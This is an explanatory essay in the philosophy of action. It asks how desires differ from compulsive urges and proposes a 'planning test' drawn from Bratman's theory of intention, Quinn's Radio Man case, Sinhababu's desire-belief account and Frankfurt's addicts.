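# Desires and compulsive urges: how intentions, plans and policies tell them apart

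## What a desire is, and why Radio Man is a problem

A desire is the state of mind of someone who wants something, and it usually has several effects at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge to do so if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of tea and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, makes her state a desire. Because the effects ordinarily occur together, the disagreement matters mainly for compulsive behaviour, where a person may do something again and again without seeming to want it.

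Two people might both turn on every radio they pass. One likes to hear voices in the house. She keeps a radio in each room, packs one for holidays and buys batteries before the old ones run out. The other cares nothing for music or news, but whenever he sees a radio that is off, he reaches for the switch. He never thinks about radios when there are none around. A film of the two walking through the same flat might show no difference between them, yet most people would say that she wants radios to be on and that he is merely driven to turn them on.

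One proposal distinguishes desires from urges by what each does when no radio is in sight. A desire tends to produce intentions about next week or next year, to enter into plans and to shape general policies, such as never travelling without a radio. A mere urge prompts the act and does little else. For convenience, this report calls the proposal the "planning test". It combines several people's work, mostly that of Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action. Bratman is a leading defender of the view that intentions play a role in long-term planning that desires and beliefs together cannot fill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes this view as now widespread.

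### Dispositions, desires and urges

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Fragility is a disposition, and a wine glass can be fragile without ever breaking. People have dispositions too, and most theories of desire make some use of them, since a person can want something while doing nothing about it.

A standing desire is one that persists while the person is neither thinking of it nor acting on it. The encyclopedia's example is Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months, though for most of that time the desire lies "in the back of his mind". An occurrent desire is one that is currently playing a role in the person's mental life, even if the person doesn't act on it. For example, someone who gets up to make breakfast while thinking longingly of bed has an occurrent desire to stay in bed.

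Philosophers disagree about whether occurrent and standing desires are both real. Some hold that only occurrent desires are desires and that a "standing desire" is just a disposition to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain things. For example, Nora notices an unfamiliar tin in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wants to try new teas, although she wasn't thinking about tea when she walked in. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire* (2021), David Pineda-Oliva, a philosopher at Girona, argues instead that all desires are dispositions, so strictly speaking none are occurrent. The planning test doesn't depend on which view is right, but it does require something that persists, because a plan someone thinks of on Tuesday for Saturday has to last after they stop thinking about it.

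An urge is a push towards an act, felt or unfelt, usually set off by a cue. A person can have both an urge and a desire. Nora's urge to put the kettle on, for example, is one of the ways her desire for tea comes out. A "mere" urge is a push with no such desire behind it. Whether a mere urge is itself a small, short-lived kind of desire is disputed, and much of the argument about Radio Man is about that. Compulsion is a condition in which urges move a person in a way that escapes normal control. What "escapes control" means is also disputed; one common answer is that the person cannot resist.

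### The motivational theory

The most widely held account of desire explains it in terms of action. In Robert Stalnaker's version (*Inquiry*, 1984), a person desires that p (where p is any state of affairs) if and only if they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true if all their beliefs were true.

The theory needs the last clause because people sometimes act on false beliefs. Bernard Williams described a man who wants gin and drinks from a glass that, unknown to him, holds petrol. He is disposed to do something that will in fact make him drink petrol, but nobody would say that he desires petrol. Stalnaker's clause correctly implies that he desires gin, because drinking from the glass would get him gin if his belief about it were true.

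If a desire were only a disposition to bring something about, a woman who tends to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. A common solution, which Michael Smith has worked out in most detail, is to require a disposition to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring the thing about. The woman has no such disposition, because if she learned of a new way to make herself stutter, she would not try it.

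One strength of the theory is that it explains directly why desires move people, since it takes a desire to be a disposition to act. Dispositions can also exist without being exercised. As Pineda-Oliva points out, this means that a sleeping person can want to visit Canada, and that a desire can persist when a stronger one wins out. Someone can even want the temperature to drop, provided that she would do something about the weather if she came to believe she could. He loosens Stalnaker's formula a little so that perceptions and memories can take the place of beliefs, which allows the theory to cover the desires of dogs.

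His main argument for the theory concerns how desires end. Someone who wants to talk to her boss about a raise stops wanting to once she has had the conversation. A disposition to bring the conversation about would end then too, because nothing is left to bring about. A rival theory holds that her desire consists in the conversation's seeming good to her. On that theory, it is hard to see why the desire should stop, since the conversation can still seem good to her long after it is over.

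In the *Introduction* to the essay collection *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the motivational theory the main "dogma" about desire and complain that philosophers presuppose it far more often than they defend it. Standard economic models of decision-making rest on the theory, as do many functionalist accounts of the mind, which define a mental state by its causes and effects.

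Some critics think that the theory excludes some genuine desires. A person can apparently wish never to have been born, though no action serves that wish. *Whimsical Desires* (*Ratio*, 2007) uses such examples to argue that desiring need not involve any disposition to act. Other critics think that the theory counts some motivations as desires when they are not. Dennis Stampe gives the example of a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double fault, and whose belief makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will produce a double fault, but she does not desire one. Radio Man's motivation also seems to fall short of desire, though it is harder to attribute to nerves.

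### Quinn's Radio Man

Warren Quinn introduced the case in *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), where he imagines himself in "a strange functional state" that disposes him to turn on radios. When he perceives that a radio nearby is off, he tries, other things being equal, to get it turned on. He does not do this to hear music, news or anything else. The disposition is "basic rather than instrumental", meaning it serves no further end. Quinn adds that the state consists of nothing more than this disposition.

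He argues that such a state gives Radio Man no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one that other considerations could outweigh. This is so even when the radio is at his elbow and turning it on would have no drawbacks. The state may causally explain why Radio Man turned on a particular radio, but it "does not make the act sensible". For the act to be sensible, Radio Man would also need to think that it leads to something good or away from something bad.

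None of this settles whether Radio Man has a desire. Quinn says in a note that he deliberately avoided the question because he is "not at all sure of the answer". Later writers have often missed this. Lauria and Deonna, and also Pineda-Oliva, present him as denying that Radio Man desires to turn on radios. The difference matters because Quinn's conclusion about reasons threatens the motivational theory only if we also assume that basic, non-instrumental desires always give a person some reason to act. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, accept that assumption and conclude that Radio Man has no desire. Their own theory explains this by his lack of any tendency to feel attracted to turning radios on. Anyone who rejects the assumption can agree with everything Quinn was sure of and still say that Radio Man has a desire, though a pointless one.

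Pineda-Oliva thinks that Radio Man has a desire, and that it rationalises what he does at least in the sense of showing his purpose. He argues that the case feels odd because Radio Man turns on radios for no further end, but people do such things all the time. Someone may follow a bird's flight with her eyes for its own sake, and nobody doubts that she wants to. To show that the missing end is what misleads us, Pineda-Oliva changes the case. Suppose a demon gives a man a disposition to be in noisy places. If the man is in a quiet room and turns on a radio, opens the windows to let in the traffic noise, starts singing, or does all of these, then surely he wants noise.

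He probably does. But the new case differs from the old one in two ways, and Pineda-Oliva mentions only one of them. The man now has an end beyond switching on a radio, and he is also resourceful, since he has several ways to reach the same result and will find another if one fails. His resourcefulness may well be what persuades us. If so, the verdict on the original case depends on how resourceful Radio Man is, and versions of the story differ on that.

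### Two readings of the case

In Quinn's wording, Radio Man is moved to act only when he sees a radio that is off. Quinn does say that Radio Man *tries* to turn the radio on, which suggests more than a reflex, and he might well look for the plug if the switch did nothing. But nothing in the description suggests that his state concerns any radios beyond those he can see.

Smithies and Weiss want Radio Man's acts to be intentional and not mere reflexes, so in their version of the case they assume that his beliefs and other desires guide him. He will enter a room because he believes that there are radios in it, and he will stay out if he believes that someone has wired them up with explosives. His staying out shows only that another motive, in this case the wish not to be blown up, can override his disposition to turn on radios. But when he enters a room to get to the radios, he takes one step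 for the sake of another, which is at least the beginning of a plan.

The planning test may treat the two men differently. Quinn's Radio Man, taken at face value, seems to have a mere urge. If he hears on Monday that his sister's house is full of radios that are turned off, he forms no intention to visit on Saturday. He has no policy of checking kitchens for radios, and when he moves house, radios don't affect where he goes.

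Whether the test counts the state of Smithies and Weiss's Radio Man as a desire depends on how much more he would do, which they do not say. If he would also put the visit to his sister in his diary, work out which bus to take and turn down another invitation for that day, the test counts his state as a desire, even though he feels no attraction to any of it. On this version of the story, the test contradicts Smithies and Weiss's verdict. If he would do nothing beyond walking through the nearest door, the answer is less clear. Smithies and Weiss mention elsewhere that the attention-grabbing thought of radios upstairs might send him up the stairs. But a thought can be a cue just as a sight can, and a push that ends when the thought fades is no nearer to a plan than one that ends when the radio is out of view. An intention that survived the interval between cue and action would count in favour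 of desire.

The two readings also matter to the motivational theory. Quinn's Radio Man fits Stalnaker's formula as worded, since reaching for the switch is a way of making it true that the radio is on. It is much less clear that he fits the stricter form, which requires him to be ready to do whatever he believes would get radios turned on. Pineda-Oliva faces a similar difficulty. He distinguishes desires from habits by saying that a specific stimulus controls a habit and that the habit always produces the same stereotyped behaviour. His example is pacing up and down whenever he answers the phone. By that criterion, a Radio Man who reaches for the switch when he sees a silent radio, and does nothing else about radios, looks more like the man pacing with his phone than like someone who wants to see Canada. Pineda-Oliva's claim that Radio Man has a desire is easier to defend on the reading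 that allows him to go looking for radios.

### Four questions that run together

Arguments about Radio Man tend to shift between four questions: whether his state is a desire, whether he endorses it, whether he could resist it, and whether his behaviour is aimed at a goal. The planning test answers only the first question, though it may bear on the others.

To endorse a motive is to stand behind it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her. Quinn doesn't say what Radio Man thinks of his condition, but later versions of the story often do. In Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 07* (2018), a demon has put a chip in the man's head, and he would rather not come near a radio because he knows what his hand will do. According to the post, he has no desire to turn on radios. That may be true, but his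 wish to avoid them doesn't prove it, because people often disown desires they have. Pineda-Oliva compares him to an addict who says she detests taking drugs while she is taking them, and whom we would naturally describe as desiring the drug and also desiring not to desire it.

The man with the chip also shows that, in the planning test, only plans that serve the object of a state should count towards its being a desire. The object here is that radios be on. He might well make plans about radios, such as keeping away from electrical shops or asking friends to put theirs in a cupboard, but these plans work against the urge.

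Whether Radio Man could resist is another separate question. Quinn's phrase "all other things being equal" suggests that he sometimes does not turn the radio on, and the version with the explosives makes this explicit. How easily someone can resist doesn't determine whether they have a desire or an urge. Most people can easily resist the urge to straighten a crooked picture in someone else's house, yet it may still be only an urge. A mother may be unable to stop herself from running towards a child who has fallen into a river, but nobody concludes from this that she does not want the child to be safe.

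That leaves the question of whether Radio Man has a goal. An observer can describe almost any regular behaviour as if it had one, and sometimes the description explains nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports Kim Sterelny's argument that drives, which need not involve any representation of an outcome, can sometimes explain behaviour as well as desires do. Radio Man might reach for the switch because of such a drive, with no thought of the radio being on. Or he might be trying to get the radio on, as Quinn says he is, in which case he would look for the plug if the switch were broken. He could spend ten minutes looking for it, with a definite goal, and never think about radios again after leaving the room.

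## How desires lead to intentions and plans

A man who spends ten minutes looking for a plug and then forgets about radios has pursued something with hardly any planning. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) explains what planning adds. Its theory is about intention rather than desire, so deriving a test for desires from it takes some work.

### Influence and control

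Philosophers once commonly held that intentions needed no theory of their own. Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* illustrates the idea with someone who raises her arm because she wants a cab and believes that raising it will help her get one. On this view, "intention" refers only to how the act, the desire and the belief fit together. Donald Davidson defended a view of this kind in 1963 but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), later saw that it leaves out intentions for the future. Someone can intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is no act yet for the desire and belief to explain.

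Bratman starts by asking why people form these future-directed intentions when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they have to act. The other is that deciding in advance helps people coordinate. His wife can meet his flight only if he has already decided which one to take, and he can plan his own weekend sensibly only if he knows when it ends.

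An example from Bratman's 1987 book shows how an intention differs from a very strong desire. Sinhababu (2013) quotes it in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* to respond to it. Bratman wants to go to the Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else then. He may still not regard the question as settled. He may be considering taking the afternoon off for a concert, and when noon comes he may go on thinking. If he *intended* to go to the library, he would normally have stopped considering the concert, and at noon he would set off. He would also have begun to work out how to get there, perhaps by looking up a bus.

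An intention controls conduct, resists reconsideration and prompts reasoning about how to carry it out, whereas Bratman calls desires "merely potential influencers of action". An intention doesn't have to follow the stronger desire, since two desires can be equally strong. Someone who likes two restaurants equally can book a table at one of them. She then intends to go there, although her desire to do so is no stronger than before.

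### How a plan fills up

Suppose Bratman is at a hotel and intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This is only part of a plan, because he hasn't decided when to leave or how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. A cab or a bus after the meeting would fit, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. If he settles on a cab at six, at six he will normally go and find one.

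His desires for speed and for saving money matter when he compares the cab with the bus, but his earlier intentions have determined what he is deciding and which options he will consider. A plan therefore guides reasoning and reduces how much of it is needed. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, made this a principle of their design for an artificial agent, whose plans have a major role in limiting how much further reasoning it must do.

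Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, adds that a plan may leave some details open for good. Someone who intends to cook pasta on Saturday needs to buy the ingredients first, but she won't plan how many grams of cheese to buy, or whether to put the oil in the trolley before the pasta. He also explains how someone can come to reconsider an option that a plan excludes. A traveller has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a musical in New York when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. Ordinarily he would ignore anything that clashed with the trip, but the concert is attractive enough to make him think again. He may still choose the musical. If he chooses the concert, he has to undo the rest of the plan, starting with the hotel.

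Most clashes are less dramatic. Bratman imagines deciding on the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finding at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. He might change his mind if he reconsidered, but reconsidering takes time, and he may have arranged other things around the theatre. If the benefit of switching wouldn't make up for the lost time and disrupted arrangements, he does better to go in. Bratman thinks people usually rely on habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering, rather than calculating this each time. He counts those habits as reasonable if they serve the person well enough in the long run. So it can be reasonable to carry out an intention that one would reasonably have dropped after reconsidering.

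### Consistency, coherence and stability

Bratman thinks that rational planners meet certain standards. One, which he calls strong consistency, is that it must be possible to carry out all of one's intentions together in the world as one believes it to be. Desires don't have to meet this standard. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he notes that he can want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both, without being irrational, but that he would be irrational if he *intended* to do both.

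Means-end coherence requires people to fill in their plans in time. If a person intends an end and believes that it requires her to intend a certain step now, she is incoherent unless she intends that step. She can satisfy the norm either by intending the step or by giving up the end. Stability requires people to be generally reluctant to reopen questions they have settled, within the limits that the theatre example suggests.

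Bratman originally defended these norms by arguing that people who follow them get more of what they rationally want over time. Some philosophers reply that the norms are a "myth", and that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. The planning test doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it needs only the tendencies that go with the norms. Ferrero (2022), in *Agency and time*, describes Bratman's later work as pairing the norms with these tendencies, so that people tend to keep their plans stable and coherent and are open to criticism when they don't. Someone who means to buy milk and forgets has fallen short of a norm, but she may still have the tendency.

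### Two conditionals

All of this concerns intentions. To reach a test for desires, we need the further assumption that people form intentions partly out of what they want, as Bratman does when he chooses between the cab and the bus. If someone wants p, and p depends on her settling something in advance, then her desire should make a difference to what she settles. A push that only responds to a cue need make no such difference. This suggests two conditionals about a person with a desire for p:

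1. If she believed that p could be secured next month only by a step today, she would tend to intend that step.
2. If she believed that another of her plans threatened p, she would tend to adjust one of them, changing either that plan or the way she means to bring p about.

These cover the first two parts of the planning test, on intentions and plans, and leave policies aside.

The first conditional is that she would intend the *step*, rather than p itself, because people can pursue things they don't strictly intend. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. If he intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs, yet his strategy seems sensible. He concludes that he intends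 to try for each target without intending to hit it. A person may pursue what she desires in the same way, without intending to achieve it, and the test should still count it as a desire.

Desires only tend to lead to plans. A woman who wants voices in the house will not sell the house to pay for batteries. One failure to plan is weak evidence that she lacks the desire if the step required a large sacrifice or if something she wanted more got in the way. It is stronger evidence if the step required little sacrifice and she knew about it.

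The second conditional is weaker for a desire than for an intention. If Bratman merely wants to play basketball and plans to finish his paper, he can skip the game without adjusting anything. The most we can expect is that he will see missing the game as a drawback of keeping to the plan, and will look for a way to do both if one is easy to find. Once he has decided to play, he is under more pressure to adjust, because he now has two conflicting plans.

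The intention must also come from the state we are testing and serve p. If someone pays Radio Man to buy batteries, his buying them is no evidence of his attitude to radios. If he sets off for the shop as soon as someone mentions a silent radio, that is only weak evidence, unless his intention would outlast that cue.

### A week with two radio-switchers

We can compare Radio Man, as Quinn describes him, with the woman who likes voices in the house, whom we will call Ruth. On Monday, each gets a notice that the electricity will be off from six to ten on Thursday evening. Each has a kitchen radio that runs on mains power or batteries, but neither has any batteries. The only nearby shop that sells them will be closed on Wednesday and Thursday. On Saturday, each will go to stay for two nights in a cottage without a radio. They both know all this, and they are equally good at planning in general.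 Radio Man, for instance, decides on Monday to buy candles.

Ruth decides on Monday evening to buy batteries after work the next day. She now has to work out which ones to buy, so she opens the back of the radio to see what size it takes. On Tuesday a colleague offers her a lift home by a route that misses the shop, and she says no without much thought. She had also promised to ring her brother at six, but she will be in the queue at the shop then, so she messages him to move the call to seven.

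Radio Man goes to the same shop for candles. He sees a display radio that is off and turns it on. Cheap batteries hang next to the till, but he pays for the candles and leaves. On Thursday his kitchen radio goes silent. He tries the switch twice, checks the plug and perhaps looks through a drawer, then goes into another room and thinks no more about it.

| Situation | Ruth | Radio Man | Comparison |
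|---|---|---|---|
| Monday morning: the kitchen radio is off | Turns it on | Turns it on | Same |
| Monday evening: the notice about Thursday | Decides to buy batteries and checks the size | Decides to buy candles | Different |
| Tuesday: a display radio in the shop is off | Turns it on | Turns it on | Same |
| Tuesday: at the till | Buys batteries | Leaves them on the rack | Different |
| Tuesday: other arrangements | Turns down a lift and moves a phone call | Changes nothing for the sake of radios | Different |
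| Thursday: the power fails | Puts in the batteries | Tries the switch, the plug and a drawer | Both try to get the radio on, but only Ruth has prepared |
| Saturday: packing for the cottage | Packs the radio | Leaves it playing on the shelf | Different |
| Sunday: at the cottage | Listens to the radio | Does nothing about radios and doesn't miss them | Different |

They behave most alike when there is a silent radio in front of them. Their differences on Monday evening and Tuesday matter most. The weekend is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cottage has no radios to turn on. Even a man who strongly wanted every radio he came across to be on would have no reason to pack one. Ruth packs hers because she wants to hear voices, so the two might differ here only in *what* they want.

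That explanation doesn't work for Thursday. Radio Man knows that at six he will be looking at a silent radio in his own kitchen, and that he can only turn it on if he has batteries. If he wanted the radios he sees to be on, that desire alone would give him a reason to act on Tuesday. The weekend would be an equally good test if he and Ruth were both going to a house full of radios with flat batteries. Ruth might still take only one set of batteries, since she needs only one radio, while someone who wanted all the radios on would take enough for every one.

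Such a person wants radios to be on for no further reason, much as someone else might like to see every book on a shelf upright, and he stocks up for the power cut. The two conditionals don't require a desire to have a point, so by them he has a desire just as Ruth does, although his is much harder to understand.

### From different weeks to different states

The week supports an argument that Ruth and Radio Man are in different kinds of mental state:

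1. They have the same beliefs about the power cut, the shop and the batteries, and the same general ability to plan.
2. Buying batteries would cost Radio Man almost nothing, and no other motive of his stands in the way.
3. Ruth forms an intention to buy batteries and protects it from other plans, while Radio Man does neither.
4. If two people are alike in beliefs, abilities and competing motives, and only one of them plans for something, the best explanation is a difference between the states that move them towards it.
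5. This difference is not merely one of strength or of object.
6. A state that combines with beliefs about the future to produce intentions differs in kind from one that only prompts an act when its cue is present.
7. So Ruth's state and Radio Man's state differ in kind.

The first three premises describe the story. The fourth is an inference to the best explanation, and in real life there are often competing explanations. A depressed woman, for example, may badly want company but not arrange any because she isn't planning anything at all. Radio Man, however, buys candles to prepare for a dark evening, so a general inability to plan can't explain why he doesn't prepare for a silent one.

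For the fifth premise, suppose that Radio Man's push is much stronger than Ruth's. He will elbow his way across a crowded shop to reach a switch, while she turns a radio on only if it is convenient. If he wanted the same thing less than she does, we would expect her to go to more trouble than he does. Even if he wanted only the radios he sees to be on, he would still have a reason to prepare for Thursday.

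The sixth premise is the easiest to resist. People who define mental states by their causes and effects can agree that the two states have different effects, but not every difference in effects makes two states different in kind. There are also intermediate cases. One man might buy batteries for a power cut tonight but not for one on Thursday, and another might buy them for Thursday but not for next month. These cases make it tempting to say that there is a single kind of state, which leads some people to prepare further ahead than others, though they don't show that the clear cases at either end are alike.

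The conclusion still allows that Radio Man has a desire, since Pineda-Oliva could accept it and reply that desires come in two kinds. To reach the planning test, we need the further premise that only states like Ruth's are desires. The way people ordinarily judge Ruth and Radio Man gives this premise some support. But most people would also say that a dog wants its dinner, even though they don't expect dogs to make long-term plans.

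### If intentions are desires

Neil Sinhababu, a philosopher at the National University of Singapore, thinks that human intentions are desires in the right circumstances, rather than something that desires lead to, as the argument so far has treated them. On his account, someone intends a result if she meets three conditions. She desires the result. She believes that a certain situation will arise and that behaving in a certain way then would make the result more likely. And if she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and belief would cause her to behave that way without further practical reasoning.

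Ruth meets these conditions on Monday night. She wants voices on Thursday, believes that she will be at the shop on Tuesday and that buying batteries there will help, and will pick them up at the till without further thought. Sinhababu says that her intention is the desire itself, and that the other two conditions describe its place in her mind.

Sinhababu thinks that this explains everything that led Bratman to treat intentions as a separate state. A desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are enough to move someone, so together they can control conduct. He points out that Bratman's library example includes a desire but no such belief. Following Hume, he adds that desires direct attention to whatever might bring about their objects, which is why wanting to get to the library makes a person think about buses.

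Sinhababu thinks it is partly unsurprising that intentions resist reconsideration, since people seldom revisit any of their attitudes unless something prompts them to. He explains why someone who intends one thing so rarely plans another that conflicts with it by saying that people form beliefs about what they are going to do. Suppose Mike believes at eight in the morning that at noon he will intend to go to the library, though he has no wish to go now. That belief still keeps him from planning to be anywhere else at noon. When intentions waver, these beliefs waver too. If Tanya switches between vodka and tequila several times on the way to the bar, her belief about what she will order changes each time.

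Some who side with Bratman about intentions think that this part of the reply succeeds. *Why Intentions?*, a 2018 paper in *Ratio*, grants that a desire-belief theorist can easily accommodate conduct control, resistance and the role of intentions in reasoning, but argues that we still need intentions to make room for a distinctively practical kind of reasoning. So it would be unwise to rest the planning test on the claim that intentions are something more than desires and beliefs.

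Under Sinhababu's conditions for intention, the test would be circular if it asked only whether a state gives rise to intentions about the future. Suppose that on Sunday night Radio Man believes that the kitchen radio will be off in the morning and that pressing the switch will turn it on. In the morning he will press it without further thought. He therefore meets Sinhababu's conditions for already intending to turn the radio on, provided that he *desires* it to be on. So we would have to know whether he has a desire before we could say whether he has an intention.

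The first conditional avoids this circle because it concerns a different step, one that the urge does not already prompt. For Sinhababu, someone intends to buy batteries if they want them as a means and are poised to buy them. Radio Man, standing at the till, is poised to buy only candles, so he does not intend to buy batteries. We can establish this without first deciding what to call the state that makes him press switches.

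Sinhababu's own account of desire seems to imply something close to the first conditional. He holds that if someone has an occurrent desire for a thing and has in mind that she can get it by doing something, she will be motivated to do it. Radio Man knows that batteries would keep his radio on. If he has this in mind at the till and feels no motivation at all to buy them, either he has no desire for the radio to be on or the desire isn't occurrent then.

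The second possibility is serious, because Sinhababu also thinks that vivid images make desires stronger. His example is Susie, who has resolved to break up with Robert. She knows exactly how he will plead with her, so she learns nothing new when he does, but seeing him plead changes her mind. Radio Man might be an extreme version of Susie, with a desire that has very little force until he sees a silent radio. Then he and Ruth would differ in how much their desires depend on what they can see, and the fifth and sixth premises of the argument would look doubtful. Sinhababu says that stable intentions are made of stable desires, and on this view Ruth's desire is merely more stable than Radio Man's.

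Whether this fits Radio Man depends on what he would do when acting takes almost no effort. Sinhababu describes images as strengthening a desire the person already has. If Radio Man has even a faint desire while he is paying for his candles, it ought to show when the shop assistant offers him free batteries and mentions that they would keep his radio going on Thursday. If he takes them for that reason, he may well be like Susie. If he declines because he has no use for them, there is no sign of a weak desire for an image to strengthen.

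So the test survives Sinhababu's reduction, though the reduction weakens it. The two conditionals still separate Ruth from Radio Man, because they depend on what intentions do, not on what intentions consist of. Similarly, Cariani says that a designer of artificial agents can give intentions a special role whether or not they reduce to beliefs and desires. But if Sinhababu is right, Ruth's desire for voices doesn't produce a further state when she decides to go to the shop. The desire becomes an intention once she has the right beliefs and is ready to act on it. Her planning then shows how her desire works when there is no radio in sight, and the case for a difference in kind depends on Radio Man having nothing that works in the same way.

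## General policies and the motives an agent stands behind

Ruth bought her batteries for one particular Thursday. If the power fails several times every winter, she would do better to keep a box of batteries in a cupboard and replace whatever she uses. She would then have a policy, which is a general intention to act in a certain way whenever a given kind of situation arises. In *Segmented Agency* (2013), a critical study of Bratman's theory, the philosopher Elijah Millgram describes Bratman's policies as open-ended plans.

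Unlike a single plan, a policy does not end once someone has carried it out, and a person can adopt one without knowing when it will next apply. Ruth's policy of never travelling without a radio commits her to nothing in particular until she books a trip. Then she has to form a more specific intention, perhaps to pack the kitchen radio on Friday, and work out the details as she would for any plan. She can also make an exception without giving up the policy. If an airline charges forty pounds for a second bag, she may leave the radio at home and still take it on her next trip.

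Policies and habits both lead people to repeat an action, but a habit is a response that a cue triggers, however much or little the person currently values the outcome. Suppose Ruth's neighbour has packed a radio so often that his hand goes to it whenever he opens a suitcase. He will pack it even for a house with a radio in every room. Ruth packs hers so that she can hear voices, and will leave it behind if she learns that the house has radios. Her policy will also lead her to take it on her first canoe trip, when there is no suitcase to remind her. Someone can even have a policy she has never acted on, such as refusing to pay a ransom, whereas a habit requires having done the thing before.

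### The third part of the planning test

Radio Man's behaviour also follows a general pattern, since he turns on any radio he sees that is off. Someone could adopt this as a policy, and Radio Man's behaviour would fit it almost perfectly. But he can behave as the policy requires without intending to follow it. Someone who intended to turn on every radio he saw would hesitate to spend a weekend with a friend who collects radios and insists on silence. Radio Man, who left the batteries on the rack, doesn't plan around radios at all, so the pattern in his behaviour is evidence of a disposition and not of a policy.

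We can now add a third conditional about a person with a desire for p:

3. If she believed that situations affecting p would keep arising, and that a general way of handling them would serve p better than deciding each time, she would tend to adopt a policy of handling them that way, or to adjust the policies she already has.

A desire can show in how a person adjusts her policies as well as in which ones she adopts. Ruth may have a policy of buying only food in the last week of the month, and her desire for voices may show in the exception she makes for batteries. The third conditional also covers cases that the first two miss, because they concern a step or a clash that the person has in view, while a policy can prepare her for situations she hasn't imagined. But it applies to fewer desires. Someone who wants to talk to her boss about a raise needs only one conversation, so we can't conclude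 anything from her having no policy about it.

The purpose of a policy may not be obvious from how the person would describe it. Millgram imagines a writer whose policy is not to start until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee, read all the relevant literature and reorganised his files. The policy's real purpose is to put off writing, though he may not realise it. If we took his description at face value, we would conclude that he has a strong desire for sharp pencils.

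### Policies that hold a motive back

A woman on a diet has a policy of not eating cake. She declines it at office birthdays and walks home by a street without a bakery. The policy is stable and shapes her plans, but it restrains a desire for cake rather than serving one.

Her policy suggests that she does not endorse her appetite for cake, at least as a guide to what she eats at present. It doesn't show that she has no desire for cake. If anything, it suggests that something draws her towards cake, since few people need a policy against eating something that doesn't tempt them. But it doesn't show that this pull is a desire, because the man with the chip in his head takes much the same precautions when he avoids electrical shops.

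As in his case, only plans that *serve* the motive count towards its being a desire. She may allow herself a slice on Sundays, decide on Thursday which bakery to go to and eat a light lunch beforehand. If her policy is too strict for that, we can ask what she would do if she no longer had a reason to diet. If her doctor told her that the diet was a mistake and she promptly booked a table for tea on Saturday, the natural explanation would be that she had wanted cake all along. If the man with the chip learned that nobody minded his turning radios on, he might stop avoiding the shops, but he still wouldn't plan to visit one.

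### Frankfurt's three addicts

Much of the modern debate about what it takes to stand behind a motive goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which Gary Watson included in his collection *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A desire to eat cake is a first-order desire, and a desire to have or be rid of that desire is a second-order one.

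Sometimes a person merely wants to *have* a desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to crave the drug but not to take it, and he may arrange things so that he can't. In other cases, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks nobody without second-order volitions counts as a person.

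Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physiological condition and equally irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything to overcome it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he wants to act on the desire to refrain. Because he identifies with that desire, he can meaningfully say that the force driving him to the drug is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. The wanton addict may be torn between taking the drug and refraining, but he doesn't care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt counts all animals that have desires, and all very young children, as wantons.

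The planning test fits well with Frankfurt's account of the unwilling addict. When the addict takes the drug, he satisfies "what is in a literal sense his own desire", even though he has withdrawn himself from it. So for Frankfurt too, a person who disowns a desire still has it.

The wanton addict shows that a person can also plan for something without taking any view of his motive. Frankfurt allows that a wanton may be highly intelligent and may deliberate about how to get the drug, but a wanton has no concern about which of his desires should move him. He could order next month's supply today and have a policy of never letting it run low. His craving would then count as a desire under the test, though he neither endorses nor rejects it.

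The willing addict's position is more complicated because a person might renew a craving without keeping a supply of the drug, or the reverse. Similarly, a man might be fond of his urge to straighten other people's pictures and refuse any treatment for it, yet never go out of his way to find a crooked one. His policy of refusing treatment protects the urge, but it gives us no reason to say that he wants pictures to be straight.

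### Watson's question about higher-order desires

It is not clear why a desire about a desire should settle where a person stands. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton with respect to her second-order volitions. Suppose the dieter wants her appetite for cake not to move her, but only because she absorbed this wish from magazines, and she doesn't care whether it prevails. The wish then seems to be just one more desire competing with the rest. A third-order desire in its favour would help only if she cared whether that one prevailed, and so on without end.

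Frankfurt had anticipated the regress and replied that when someone identifies *decisively* with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to ask. Watson finds this unhelpful. He argues that a decisive commitment is arbitrary if it is only a refusal to go up another level, and that if it is something more, the commitment explains identification without any need for the levels. He adds that people can commit themselves directly to courses of action, and that they usually begin by asking what is most worth doing and only rarely by asking which of their desires should win.

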